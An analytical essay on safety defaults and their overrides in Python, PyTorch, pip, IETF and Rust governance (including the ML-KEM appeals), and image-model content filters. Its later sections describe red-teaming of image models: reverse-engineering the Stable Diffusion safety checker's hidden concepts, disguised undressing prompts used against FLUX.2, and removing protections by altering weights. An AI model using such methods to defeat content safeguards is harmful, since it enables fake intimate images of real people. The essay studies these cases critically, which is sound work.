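It did not help administrators who could not edit the programs they ran. Many companies use certificates they issue themselves on their networks, and Python now rejected these unless someone added them to the system's trusted list. According to a message on Python's bug tracker, the developers had suspected this would be a problem but put off dealing with it until Linux distributors had looked at it. The only way to turn off the check for a whole program was to replace one of Python's internal functions, which Gaynor "highly discouraged".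 Some administrators delayed installing the new releases and so missed any other fixes in them.

*PEP 493* (Coghlan, Kuska and Lemburg, 2015) proposed letting administrators decide separately whether to update Python and whether to check certificates. Its main tool was an environment variable, PYTHONHTTPSVERIFY, which let an administrator turn off the check without changing the program. Python 2.7.12 added the variable about eighteen months after the default changed to refusal. In the meantime, Red Hat had given its customers a configuration file for the same purpose, which left checking off unless an administrator enabled it.

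Barry Warsaw, the developer appointed to rule on PEP 493, disliked an early draft's tone. When Coghlan referred to "improved default behaviour", Warsaw asked "for whom?" and pointed out that it was no improvement for people whose applications had stopped working (Coghlan, 2015, *Request for pronouncement on PEP 493 (HTTPS verification backport guidance)*). Warsaw accepted a revised version in March 2016 and thanked Coghlan for resolving these concerns (Coghlan, 2016, *Accepted*).

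An attacker who can set the variable can turn off the check. Coghlan and colleagues thought this increased the risk only slightly, because anyone with that much access could already do worse, but it was one reason they left the variable out of Python 3. The override therefore applied only to an old version of Python that was nearing the end of its support.

PyTorch's developers introduced their equivalent variable on the same day as the refusal, also to help people who cannot edit the calls to torch.load. The variable was particularly useful because version 2.6 contained both the new default and the fix for CVE-2025-32434. A company with many old programs could install the fix at once, set the variable, and adapt the programs later. However, PyTorch's documentation gives no date for removing the variable, so the company has no set deadline for adapting them.

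### pip: a refusal written by the distributor

On many Linux systems, pip, the standard installer for Python packages, could damage the operating system. The system's own tools often use the same copy of Python as its users, so installing a newer version of a shared package may break those tools. On Fedora, an unlucky pip command could disable dnf, the program that installs and repairs the system's software. *PEP 668* (Thomas, Klose and colleagues, 2021) proposed a marker file that lets an operating system's distributor make pip refuse such installations. Users can still install packages in a virtual environment, a separate folder that the system's tools ignore.

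Thomas and colleagues meant the refusal to stop well-meaning people from breaking their own computers, and stressed that it was not a security boundary. They proposed no warning stage but strongly recommended that distributors add the marker only in a new major version of the system, so that pip would not suddenly start refusing on a machine someone already relied on. Python itself comes without the marker, so pip refuses only if the distributor adds it.

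The distributor also writes the error message. Debian's first suggests installing Debian's own version of the package, creating a virtual environment, or using pipx, a tool that creates one automatically. It mentions the override, --break-system-packages, only at the end, whereas PyTorch's message puts the riskiest remedy first. PyPA's *Externally Managed Environments*, the current specification, requires the override to be off by default and to "carry some connotation that its use is risky".

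With this override, pip may install a package that takes precedence over the system's copy, but it still must not delete the system's files. A user who makes a mistake can therefore usually recover.

A critic in the discussion thread *PEP 668* thought the approach favored distributors over ordinary users, and predicted that most people would use an environment variable to override the block permanently. This was most likely in containers, isolated packages that usually hold one application, because a broken system tool matters less there and the owner can easily rebuild the container. PEP 668 gives distributors conflicting advice, suggesting in one place that they might leave the marker out of container images and in another that they should keep it. PythonSpeed's *Externally managed environments* reports that ordinary pip installations fail in the standard Debian 12 and Ubuntu 24.04 images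 but work in the official Python image.

### When an override becomes routine

| Change | Notice | What the user sees | Narrowest override | Broadest override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| torch.load in PyTorch 2.6 | About six months of warnings | An error with two remedies, the riskier one first | Approve one function or class | Environment variable for a program |
| Tar extraction in Python 3.14 | Two years of warnings | An error for the rejected file, perhaps after others have been extracted | Choose a filter for one extraction | Set a filter for a program |
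| HTTPS in Python 2.7.9 | No warnings | A failed connection | Trust one certificate | Environment variable, added eighteen months later |
| pip | No warnings, but usually only in a new version of the system | The distributor's instructions, with the override last | An option for one command | Environment variable or configuration file |

Developers have written some of these overrides into files that run repeatedly. A developer of the firmware project coreboot added `--break-system-packages` to *util/docker/jenkins-node* because the project's container would no longer build (Singer). The proposed changes to fairseq and Bark likewise put `weights_only=False` into the program. These examples show how an override becomes permanent but not how often this happens, so they don't test the critic's prediction about "the majority" of pip users.

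The same kind of edit can be harmless or reckless, depending on what it puts at risk. Singer's option endangers a container that coreboot's developers can rebuild, while the setting in Coqui TTS endangers the computer of anyone who uses that copy to open an untrusted voice file. Clear wording also helps other people understand the edit. A container user in the discussion thread *PEP 668* preferred --break-system-packages to deleting the marker file because other people reading the build instructions would understand the option. Someone reviewing Coqui's code could easily mistake weights_only=False for a technical detail.

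Longer notice would not have helped with this, because programmers can write `weights_only=False` at any point in the warning period. PyTorch's developers would probably help more by putting the narrow remedy first in the error message and approving more of the harmless types that people commonly save. Administrators can already override every `weights_only=False` in downstream code by setting `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`, but programs that need unrestricted loading will then stop working until someone adapts them.

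## How objections are weighed and appealed

When Mikayla Gawarecki announced PyTorch's stricter torch.load on the developers' forum, nobody replied. Whatever people had said, the maintainers could have decided either way, because PyTorch's rules require a public discussion but give the maintainers the final decision. Objectors have more power at the IETF, where a few people with a sound objection can hold up a proposal that almost everyone else supports, and in Rust, where one member of the responsible team can do the same.

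### Rough consensus and the hundred supporters

*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains how the chair of a working group should recognize rough consensus. It was published as RFC 7282, an informational document that binds nobody. Resnick argues that a chair who asks whether everyone is happy with a design will always hear objections, because every design has drawbacks, so it is more useful to ask whether anyone cannot live with it, and why.

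The group then has to address each objection, either by changing the design or by giving a reason not to. For example, if someone complains that a protocol is clumsy, the group may answer that it already has a lot of working code for something similar. The chair can then declare rough consensus even if the objector still disagrees.

In Resnick's main example, a working group has over 100 active participants, and nearly all of them support a new protocol. Five people object that it will congest the network and has no way to slow down when that happens, but nobody answers them. When the chair asks for final comments, 100 people reply that the document is ready. By Resnick's test there is still no consensus, "not even rough consensus", because none of the hundred replies addresses congestion. The group could add a way to slow down, show that the congestion won't occur, or explain why it is worth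 tolerating. The chair could then go ahead even if the same five people still objected.

Resnick also describes the reverse case, in which five people can prevail over a hundred. Six experts do all the work in a small group, and five of them reject the sixth's elegant new algorithm because the existing one is well understood and widely used. The sixth recruits a hundred people, mostly from the same company, who write in to support the new algorithm. The chair asks each of them for any information the group has not considered, and none of them answers. The chair may then find rough consensus for keeping the existing algorithm. Resnick admits that this is probably the hardest call a chair could face, and that an appeals body would find it "incredibly difficult" to review.

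At IETF meetings, chairs sometimes ask each side to hum instead of raising hands. The hum gives the chair a rough idea of which proposal to discuss first, without producing a number that people might mistake for a result. A chair who declares the louder side the winner has taken a vote, which the IETF can't sensibly do because it has no members and anyone who joins a mailing list can take part.

Some people doubted that the IETF worked this way. An early reader objected in *Review of* (2013) that Resnick's draft changed existing practice instead of clarifying it, because the official guidelines had long told groups to follow their "dominant view". Resnick acknowledged the difference in the final version. The current guidelines also state that 51% is not rough consensus and that 99% is better than rough, which gives some support to a chair who wants to think in percentages.

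Resnick's test works better for arguments about design than for arguments about breakage. If a hundred users report that a new check rejects their files, the hundredth report adds no new argument, but the number of reports is evidence of how much harm the check does. Maintainers who adopted the test would have to consider that number as part of the objection, much as Rust's developers count the packages that stop compiling.

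### Whether mail providers should publish "reject"

The IETF had to weigh harm to bystanders when it revised DMARC, an email standard that lets domain owners ask other providers to refuse mail that fails a check. Yahoo's "reject" policy had disrupted mailing lists in 2014. Participants disagreed about whether the standard should tell domains not to publish a "reject" policy if their users post to mailing lists.

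The argument for prohibiting "reject" is that it protects the domain owner but harms list operators and subscribers. An internet standard should help mail systems work together, and this setting stops mail that people have asked to receive. The argument against a prohibition is that forged mail also hurts people, and "reject" is the policy most likely to keep it away from them entirely. Large providers were already using "reject" and could ignore the IETF, so a prohibition might have achieved little except to make the standard look unrealistic. It would also have contradicted ten years of standard advice, which *New RFC 9989 for DMARC and updated guidance for postmasters* summarizes as starting with "none", moving to "quarantine" and finishing with "reject".

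The outcome depends on two phrases with fixed meanings in IETF documents. "MUST NOT" is an absolute prohibition, while "SHOULD NOT" allows exceptions if someone has understood the consequences. The standard uses the weaker phrase for domain owners. The same article quotes the standard's advice that domains for general-purpose email "SHOULD NOT deploy" a "reject" policy, and Egressif, an email company, reports similar advice for domains whose users post to mailing lists.

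The stronger requirement applies to receivers, which "MUST NOT reject incoming messages solely on the basis of" the sender's policy. If they know nothing else about a message, they must treat "reject" as "quarantine", so the message should go to the spam folder. A domain owner can still ask for a block, but the receiver now needs a further reason to carry it out.

Mailing-list operators therefore gained a good deal, but forwarding and mailing lists still break DMARC's check, as EmailLabs, another email company, points out. Under the new rule, a subscriber may have to look for a message in the spam folder, which is better than losing the subscription because the message bounced.

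The IETF lists Todd Herr and John Levine as the draft's authors. Levine had publicly criticized Yahoo's policy in 2014, so it helped that the chairs, rather than the authors, were responsible for judging consensus. A document shepherd, here Tim Wicinski, also prepares a report for the steering group on how a draft was handled. These reports normally cover how solid the consensus was and whether anyone has threatened to appeal. Wicinski last revised his report in September 2024, and the draft's final revision dates from April 2025. According to *IETF publishes updated DMARC specification* (2026), the new version came out on 20 May 2026, after work that had begun in earnest around 2019. DMARC is now a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track, but Yahoo and other providers can still ignore it.

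### Where an appeal can go

Someone who thinks the chairs have misjudged consensus can appeal under RFC 2026, the IETF's rules of procedure. The complaint goes first to the chairs, then to the area director responsible for the group, then to the whole steering group (the IESG), and finally to the Internet Architecture Board (the IAB). The appellant has two months to appeal after a decision becomes public. The appellant can argue either that the group did not properly consider their views or that it made a technical mistake serious enough to put its work at risk.

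The IAB can annul the steering group's decision, restore the previous situation, and recommend what to do next. It cannot make the steering group's decision itself, so an appellant who wins gets a new decision, which may be the same as the first. Only people who claim that the rules themselves are inadequate can make one further appeal, to the trustees of the Internet Society.

### The ML-KEM appeals

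The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein has used most of this path since April 2025. His appeals concern TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on encryption keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers. A "hybrid" connection combines ML-KEM with an older method, so an attacker has to break both. The disputed draft, by Deirdre Connolly, describes how to use ML-KEM alone. Nobody proposed to abolish the hybrid. IETF's *Post-quantum hybrid ECDHE-MLKEM Key Agreement for TLSv1.3* records that the steering group approved it separately in June 2026.

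Opponents see no reason to give up the second layer. In the mailing-list thread *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, Lee (2026) estimated that it adds 32 bytes and less than a millisecond of computing time. If someone finds a serious weakness in ML-KEM, attackers may be able to read all the connections they have recorded that relied on it alone. Opponents also expect many readers to take any RFC as an endorsement. On a campaign page at cr.yp.to (2026), Bernstein accuses the US National Security Agency (NSA) of paying for a weaker standard.

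Supporters reply that one method is simpler to use than two, and that some governments and certification bodies follow the US standards agency, which chose ML-KEM through a long public competition. Products already include the option. In the same thread, Dukhovni (2026) argued that publication would give people who had chosen the option a stable description of how to use it. The draft marks the option as not recommended.

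#### From the chairs to the IAB

In April 2025 the chairs asked whether the TLS working group should adopt the draft. Paul Wouters, the area director responsible for the group, later reported on the IETF (2025) list that 23 people were in favour, 6 were against and 1 was ambivalent. The chairs declared consensus after two weeks, and Bernstein complained the same day that they had ignored objections to "basic flaws". Wouters replied on the IETF (2025) list that ML-KEM had no known basic flaws and that a preference for hybrids was not evidence of one.

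The two were arguing about different things. Bernstein objected to the lack of a fallback, which matters because nobody can rule out an undiscovered flaw. Wouters was right that this is partly a judgement about risk, but Resnick's test is whether the group has answered an objection, and an objector does not need to prove that ML-KEM is broken to deserve an answer. Wouters gave one in a later email, citing the extra complexity of hybrids, the demand for the pure version and the group's agreement not to recommend it.

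That email took more than six months to arrive. In June 2025 Bernstein complained to the two security area directors, and Wouters declined to process the complaint, mainly because a passage in it rejected the rights the IETF claims over contributions. Bernstein appealed to the steering group in August. In IESG's *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025), the group denied the appeal, found no fault in the directors' procedure and did not rule on whether the chairs had judged consensus correctly. It gave Bernstein 14 days to refile.

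He filed again on 15 October. The IESG (2025) narrowed the dispute to the question it had left open and asked the responsible area director, Wouters, to answer it. Wouters agreed with the chairs.

Bernstein then turned to the IAB. In a complaint published at cr.yp.to (2026), he argued that Wouters had overstated the draft's support and understated the opposition. The IAB denied an appeal from him on 30 June 2026, but said that the area director's first description of the adoption call "did not accurately describe the record". Opponents quoted this so widely that the IAB issued a clarification, which Wouters (2026) posted to the same mailing-list thread. The IAB had not found bad faith or a lack of consensus.

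#### Three last calls

Opponents achieved more by objecting within the working group than by appealing. After first asking in late 2025 whether the draft was ready to publish, the chairs told the IETF list that there was no consensus to publish it as it stood. The largest group wanted to publish it unchanged, but a significant number wanted changes and a few opposed publishing it at all. The chairs asked for new text about the reasons to prefer hybrids.

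The chairs asked again in February 2026, and Bernstein calls this a vote that the NSA lost on his campaign page. In June they asked a third time. According to IETF's *WG Last Call* (2026), the main question was now whether to publish such a document at all, and the group would drop the draft without rough consensus.

Both sides seem to have treated this as an election. Lee told a cryptography mailing list that "the vote closes July 8". Bernstein complained that the NSA was packing the discussion and cited a supportive message from NSA employee Mike Jenkins, who had never written to the group's list before. Wouters (2026) objected to "ballot stuffing" at an organization "that doesn't even have a ballot box". Gutmann (2026) replied to another defender of the IETF that it does vote, whatever it calls the process, and that both sides had tried to stack the vote.

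On 19 July the chairs declared rough consensus to publish. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that they put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. A European Commission official asked how they had weighed the responses, but Joseph Salowey, one of the chairs, declined to release further analysis.

Ivezic, a security consultant, thinks publishing the document is defensible but criticizes the chairs over the fraction. That seems fair. If the fraction influenced the decision, people need to know whom the chairs counted. Otherwise, the chairs didn't need it, and it would have been more useful to explain clearly why they considered each main objection answered.

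One late objection did change the text. Jacob Appelbaum pointed out that ML-KEM can show the other party raw output from a computer's random-number generator, which could help an attacker if the generator is faulty. One participant thought this kind of technical argument could defeat the draft on its own, while Dukhovni (2026) dismissed it as scaremongering. The chairs had a passage about randomness added, and an explanation that the "not recommended" mark means only that the IETF has made no statement about the method's suitability. Muhammad Usama Sardar, an earlier critic, said the revised draft had resolved his technical objections, but Tanja Lange, another cryptographer, wrote that none of hers had been addressed.

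The steering group (IESG) then issued a *Last Call*, inviting comments from the whole IETF until 13 August 2026. By the start of August, Bernstein's appeals had led to a second review of the adoption decision and a mild rebuke of Wouters, but had not reversed any decisions.

### Rust's final comment period

Rust's teams rely less on one person's judgement. When the discussion of an RFC seems complete, a member of the responsible team proposes to accept, reject or postpone it. A bot then posts a list of the team's members, and each ticks a box to approve the proposal. The final comment period begins when a majority has approved, at most two members have not answered, and nobody on the team has an open concern. It lasts ten days for an ordinary RFC, and anyone, on the team or not, can raise something new during that time.

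A team member registers a concern by giving it a name in a message to the bot. While the concern is open, the final comment period cannot begin. If it has already begun, the bot moves the proposal back to the previous stage, and the ten days start again later. The member who registered the concern usually marks it as resolved, either because the proposal has changed or because other members have persuaded them. People outside the team have to convince a member to register a concern for them.

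Members can also delay a change by objecting in a meeting, as Jack Huey did with the never-type change in April 2026. Huey did not defeat the proposal, but the delay gave developers time to repair some of the affected packages.

An IETF participant cannot veto a proposal. In February 2026, Kobeissi (2026) asked the TLS chairs to treat his criticism of the ML-KEM draft as a "blocking objection", and David Adrian replied that "Rough consensus is not veto-based." In Rust, a team member's concern is close to a veto while it remains open. The Rust rule protects a lone dissenter from a chair who isn't listening, but a member who registers a concern and then gets busy can unintentionally hold up a proposal for months.

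### Who gets tired, who is missing and who judges

Bernstein (cr.yp.to, 2026) complains that dissenters have to explain their objections in detail at every last call, while supporters can just write "+1". He thinks the process favours people who can "afford to keep showing up", such as employees whose companies pay them to attend. According to Resnick, an unanswered objection still counts after its author gives up, and a hundred messages of "+1" do not answer it. This protects dissenters only if the chair keeps track of old objections, and a chair who has to read hundreds of messages about the same draft may not.

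Persistent objectors can wear down the other side too. Bernstein's appeals occupied the steering group and the IAB from August 2025 to June 2026, and much of the correspondence was about copyright notices and the format of complaints. The third last call also looks less unfair because the first one failed when the chairs agreed with the objectors that the draft needed work. They could hardly ask for changes and then refuse to consider the result.

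Affected users are often absent from these discussions. Most people who depend on TLS have never heard of its working group, and most people who load a model have never read PyTorch's developer forum. The IETF's defenders point out that anyone may join, but when newcomers arrived in July 2026, a participant in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* wrote that the chairs were "free to ignore their messages" because the newcomers had not taken part before.

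That goes further than Resnick, who would have the chair ask newcomers for their reasons and would require a good point to be answered even if the person who raised it then disappears. Organizations have an easier time being heard. Two industry standards bodies sent formal statements in favour of the ML-KEM draft, and the chairs cited them as evidence of demand. Rust's Crater runs partly make up for missing users by finding code that a change would break, even if its author never comments.

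The officials who hear IETF appeals work closely with one another. At cr.yp.to (2025), Bernstein points out that the area directors make up the steering group, which appoints the chairs, so none of them is "even marginally independent". In one of his appeals, he also complained that the area directors had not stood aside despite conflicts of interest.

The steering group's defence is that both security directors did stand aside when it considered the first appeal, and that RFC 2026 lets officials choose how to handle a complaint. The IAB accepted a similar argument about discretion in an earlier appeal, and added that some of Bernstein's complaints had skipped steps in the process. The IAB helps choose area directors by confirming their appointment, but its later criticism of Wouters suggests that it does not simply protect other officials.

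Even so, the steering group sent the central question back to Wouters, who had argued about it with Bernstein in public the day after the chairs' decision. The rules allowed this, but a director from another area could have answered it, and the losing side would have found that answer much easier to believe. Rust brought in reserve moderators as outside reviewers after its 2021 moderation dispute, but they do not review technical decisions, so a programmer whose code stops compiling still has to persuade someone on the team that made the change.

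## Content filters in open image-model releases

The people an image filter protects are even less likely than PyTorch's users to join a project's discussions. Someone who appears in a fake intimate image may never have heard of the program that made it. Developers of open image models have to decide for them what to restrict, knowing that anyone can download and alter what they release.

### Where a developer can restrict output

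Developers can leave certain pictures out of the training data, so that the model learns little about how to imitate them. They can also train the finished model further to suppress some kinds of content, or add a filter that examines each picture the model generates. They can publish the model under a licence that forbids certain uses.

| Place | Who can change it after release |
|---|---|
| Training data | Only the developer can repeat the original training, but anyone with the weights can train the model on more pictures |
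| Weights | Anyone who has them, with enough skill, data and computing power |
| Output filter | Whoever runs the software |
| Licence | Only the owner of the rights, who may have given up the power to withdraw permission |

These restrictions have to be ready on the day of release. Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, points out in its post *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) that a developer who later finds a weakness cannot fully withdraw the copies people already have.

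### How the original safety checker works

Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written descriptions, came out in August 2022. The research group CompVis and the company Runway developed it, using computing power from a third organization, Stability AI. Many programmers ran it through Diffusers, Hugging Face's open-source library for image-generating models, which included a safety checker. Boykis, in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, goes through the checker's code:

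1. Stable Diffusion generates a picture but does not show it to the user yet.
2. Another model, CLIP, turns the picture into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content. CLIP's developers trained it on captioned pictures, so a picture and a phrase that describes it have similar embeddings.
3. The checker compares the picture's embedding with 17 stored ones, each of which represents a sexual concept. It measures how alike they are by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated ones.
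4. Each concept has its own threshold. If the similarity exceeds the threshold for even one concept, the checker flags the picture.
5. Diffusers replaces every pixel of a flagged picture with black. It tells the user that it may have detected "NSFW" content (not safe for work, usually meaning sexual or violent) and suggests trying again.

In symbols, if *v* is the picture's embedding, *cᵢ* a stored concept and *tᵢ* its threshold, the checker calculates

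*sᵢ* = cos(*v*, *cᵢ*) − *tᵢ* + *a*

and flags the picture if any *sᵢ* is above zero. The adjustment *a* is normally zero. But the checker first compares the picture with a separate set of "special care" concepts. A match there does not black out the picture by itself, but it raises *a* to 0.01, which makes all 17 tests slightly stricter. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.195 to a concept with a threshold of 0.200. It normally passes with a score of −0.005. After a "special care" match its score is 0.005, and the user gets a black square.

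The thresholds were chosen by hand. According to a comment in the code, raising *a* strengthens the filter "at the cost of increasing the possibility of filtering benign images".

### Harmless pictures that the checker flags

Boykis came across the checker when a prompt about dolphins, meant to produce an illustration for a blog post, returned a black square. The code showed how the checker reached its decision, but not which of the 17 concepts the image had resembled.

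Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested the checker for false positives on three collections of photographs, all of which they treated as harmless. It flagged 1.1% of 11,685 pictures without people, 1.2% of 11,628 everyday scenes with people, and 4.7% of 11,106 pictures gathered from the web with looser rules.

The errors were more common for some subjects than for others. In the web collection, the checker flagged 5.5% of pictures of women and 4.1% of pictures of men, though the two rates were almost equal in the everyday scenes. It flagged 9.1% of pictures of children, many of them babies in nappies or without clothes. It also flagged sausages, bananas and doughnuts, apparently because of their shapes. Two other classifiers in the audit flagged none of the pictures that showed only food.

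The audit used photographs, so the rates for generated pictures may differ. Leu and colleagues also could not say how much sexual content the checker misses, because they lacked a reliable collection of such pictures and had ethical objections to downloading one. The audit therefore measures only one of the two kinds of error a maintainer would need to know about before letting the checker block pictures. Still, an error rate of one in 21 is high for software that shows the user only a black square, because the user cannot tell whether the decision was correct.

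People who wanted to use the checker for their own projects drew different conclusions from its mistakes. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski (2023) rejected it for research on image editing because of its "high false positive rate", but considered it suitable for warning users and hiding pictures that might offend them. In the thread *Safety checker is way too sensitive*, a user of a public demonstration made a private copy without the checker, found that the blocked pictures were harmless and nearly identical to one that had passed, and asked for a button to turn the checker off. SimianLuo, replying for the demonstration's developers, refused because the model sometimes produced sexual pictures, but said users were free to run their own copy.

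Drawing the line between public pages and private copies seems sensible. Visitors to a public page have not chosen to see sexual pictures, and the developers are responsible for what it displays. Someone running a private copy has made a choice, at least about their own exposure.

### Keeping the concepts secret

The checker's developers published its code, its thresholds and the embeddings of its 17 concepts, but not the words behind those embeddings. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, natolambert wrote an explanation for a Stable Diffusion model's page on Hugging Face, saying that the concepts were "intentionally hidden" to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. Another user asked for at least broad hints about what it detected besides nudity. People might want to be sure that it would catch certain things, or to know whether it was hiding too much.

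A copy of CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* has "More information needed" for both the developer and the licence.

In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues called the filter "obfuscated and poorly documented" and said this made it hard for developers to prevent misuse in their applications. Within months of the release, they worked out the filter's concepts from the embeddings and found that it targeted sexual content but not violence. A developer who assumed that "safety" covered violence would have had no protection against it and no documentation to check.

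Secrecy therefore hid the information from ordinary users much better than from people skilled enough to recover it. The developers could have published a plain description, such as "sexual content only", without telling attackers anything they couldn't learn by trying a few prompts. Nearly two years after the release, Leu and colleagues still described the details of the 17 concepts as unrevealed.

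Safe Stable Diffusion, a variant built on Schramowski's research, instead steers the model away from unwanted content as it generates an image. MindSpore Lab's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, which documents one version, lists all the unwanted concepts in plain English, from "hate" and "harassment" to "cruelty". Programmers can edit the list and choose among four steering strengths. This variant also runs the black-image checker, but it keeps the flagged originals separately so that programmers can see whether the checker was right.

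### Why Diffusers made the checker optional

In October 2022, about two months after Stable Diffusion's release, the Diffusers maintainers gave programmers the first supported way to turn the checker off, though it stayed on by default. The release notes, as copied by the security company Safety, list the change as "Give more customizable options for safety checker" and credit it to Patrick von Platen, a maintainer.

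A programmer who turns the filter off sees a warning, which MindSpore Lab's version of the code reproduces. In the warning, the Diffusers team and Hugging Face "strongly recommend" keeping the filter on wherever the public can see the results. They accept turning it off only to analyze how the model behaves or to audit its output. They also remind programmers to comply with Stable Diffusion's licence.

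The maintainers' reason is a good one for research, because researchers cannot measure what a model produces if the software blacks out the pictures they want to study. Leu and colleagues could not have counted the checker's mistakes if they had seen only its black squares. In the course forum thread *Lesson 9 official topic*, a poster shared the new setting with students for "experimentation and research" and told them not to use it in anything public-facing. But Diffusers users can turn the checker off without giving a reason, and the warning appears to the programmer who starts the software, not to the people who later use it or appear in its pictures.

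The new setting also limited developers to blacking out flagged pictures or not checking at all. Lightrun's *Allow safety checker pipeline configuration that returns boolean array*, a copy of a GitHub discussion, records a developer's request for a third option. The checker already produced a yes-or-no result for each picture, and the developer wanted to use it to cover flagged pictures with an overlay that adult users could click through, as Reddit does. Diffusers made this difficult, so an application developer who wanted only to warn users had to write extra code or give up the checker.

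A Hugging Face employee, posting as meg-huggingface, agreed that the company should offer gentler options such as blurring. She wrote that the existing approach had come out of discussions with Stability AI and "definitely wasn't one I had recommended". Hugging Face had too few engineers free to do the more nuanced work, and it would want Stability AI to agree to any change. Another participant asked why Stability AI had a say, since it neither maintained the original code nor was listed as an author on the research paper.

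Diffusers' maintainers controlled the code and had been able to make the whole checker optional. But a small change that would have kept more people using the checker had to wait for staff and for another company's consent.

Hugging Face's *Ethical guidelines for developing the Diffusers library* (2023) later announced a framework to guide the maintainers' technical decisions. In *Diffusers' Ethical Guidelines*, Hugging Face promises to explain those decisions to users and to anticipate the technology's risks. The guidelines list "encouraging safety in deployment" among their examples but do not specify how accurate a filter should be before it blocks by default.

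### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the training data

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022 and moved the main restriction into the training data. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that the company had removed sexual images before training. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, gave child protection as the reason and wrote that the choice was to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW." A model that has learned what children and sexual images look like can combine the two, even if its training data contained no picture of abuse.

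Users accused the company of censorship. Members of Unstable Diffusion, a group that makes sexual images with AI, planned to raise money for models without such limits. One of the group's moderators argued that the new tools should be as unrestricted as an artist's brush.

Mostaque replied that anyone who wanted sexual content could add it by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of pictures. He thought the company should supply a clean base and let users add to it, like toppings on a pizza, because adding material to a model was much easier than removing it. He also said that no critic had explained why it would make sense to publish a model trained on images of both children and sexual content.

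Users also complained that prompts naming a popular artist, such as Greg Rutkowski, no longer gave the expected style, and they suspected that Stability AI had removed artists' work. Mostaque said it had not. The results changed because the company had replaced OpenAI's CLIP, which interprets the prompts, with a version trained on public data from the nonprofit LAION, and the new version recognized fewer artists' and celebrities' names.

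Stability AI's filter probably wrongly removed many ordinary pictures of people, especially women, from the model's training data. The company filtered pictures using scores from LAION's own classifier, and for version 2.0 it discarded any picture rated more than 10% likely to be unsafe. Leu and colleagues later audited what appears to be the same classifier. At a much more lenient cut-off of 70%, it wrongly flagged 18.5% of the pictures of women in the web collection and 0.7% of those of men. Stability AI's stricter cut-off would have flagged at least as many.

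About two weeks later Stability AI released version 2.1. The company had found that the filter removed too many harmless pictures of people, so it loosened the filter by raising the cut-off to 98% for the last part of the training. The filter was still meant to remove adult content, and users who wanted an unrestricted model still had to make their own.

A picture wrongly filtered out of the training data is harder to notice than an output wrongly replaced with a black square. The user sees only that the model draws people badly, and cannot find out which pictures are missing. The error is also harder to correct, because changing the training filter's cut-off requires more training, while a programmer can adjust the old output checker's threshold by editing one number.

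With the training data filtered, the safety checker, which screens finished pictures, became less prominent. On 24 November, the day of The Decoder's dispute, patrickvonplaten (2022), in *Make sure warning is not displayed for safety checker*, changed version 2.0's settings so that programmers who ran it without the checker saw no warning. Version 2.1 also came without the checker switched on, and users in the thread *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?* had to work out how to add it. A later reply in *SDXL Safety Checker* confirmed that Diffusers did not include the checker for SDXL, Stability AI's next large model, and gave code for adding it. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* presents filtered training data as a way to prevent harmful pictures "in the first place".

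Filtering the training data has an advantage over an output filter that anyone can switch off. But an output check is still useful, because no classifier removes every unsafe picture from a collection of millions, and people can add such pictures back.

### FLUX.2 and its tests

Black Forest Labs uses all four kinds of restriction in FLUX.2, a family of five models for generating and editing pictures. It removed pornographic images from the training data, along with known child sexual abuse material, which the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, helped it remove. It then trained the models further to suppress their ability to make such material or fake intimate images of real people. It supplies output filters with the open-weight models, and the licence for the most capable ones requires users to filter or review what they make.

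Before each release, the company had an outside firm, Cinder, try to make the model produce forbidden pictures. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts in all. Some were written descriptions of a picture, and others were photographs with instructions to alter them, for instance by undressing the person shown. Cinder made some requests directly and disguised others. It ran the same tests on earlier checkpoints of FLUX.2 and on rival models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

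Human reviewers judged the results. To decide whether a picture might be a fake intimate image, they considered whether the person was undressed and still identifiable. For child abuse material, they considered apparent age, nudity and other sexual features. They also recorded how the model had avoided a request, such as by ignoring it or cropping the picture. Considering whether the person is identifiable is a big improvement on the original checker's method, which looks for resemblance to sexual concepts and cannot distinguish a real person from an imaginary one.

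Black Forest Labs reports that the additional training cut successful attacks by 77% to 98% compared with earlier checkpoints, and that its models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models. The smaller models, called "klein", did best.

The reductions of 77% and 98% are relative, so they don't show how many of the 3,800 prompts still worked. If 500 had worked on an early checkpoint, a 77% reduction would leave 115 and a 98% reduction would leave 10. The company's chart doesn't show this number either, because it compares each model with the worst one tested, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0. The company chose the tester, set the task and published the results itself, but using an outside firm and human judges makes the comparison more credible than an internal test would be.

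The tests measured only failures to block. Black Forest Labs published no figure for how often the additional training worsened results for harmless requests, such as a medical illustration or a study for a nude painting. The company shows that the models still rank well in general quality comparisons, but a problem confined to a few subjects would barely affect those rankings.

Black Forest Labs acknowledges a larger gap in the evaluation, which "could not directly measure robustness to adversarial modification". Nobody tested how well the protections survive when someone deliberately alters the weights. The company expects its protections to raise the expertise, data and computing power needed to do this. That is plausible, because someone who wants a model to draw what it has never seen must first collect examples. But the reaction to Stable Diffusion 2.0 suggests that some people will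 do the work, and everybody else can then download the altered model. The 77–98% figure therefore applies only to FLUX.2 as released, and a determined abuser would choose an altered copy.

### Licences that restrict use

Stable Diffusion's first licence included a list of forbidden uses. The list, reposted in AlphaNeural's *"Attachment A" from Stable Diffusion's original license*, includes exploiting minors, harassing people and spreading personal information that could harm someone. Hugging Face calls this type of licence an OpenRAIL and recommends it for combining free access with restrictions on use. The list does not mention filters, so users could turn off the safety checker without breaking the rules, as long as they did not use the model for a forbidden purpose.

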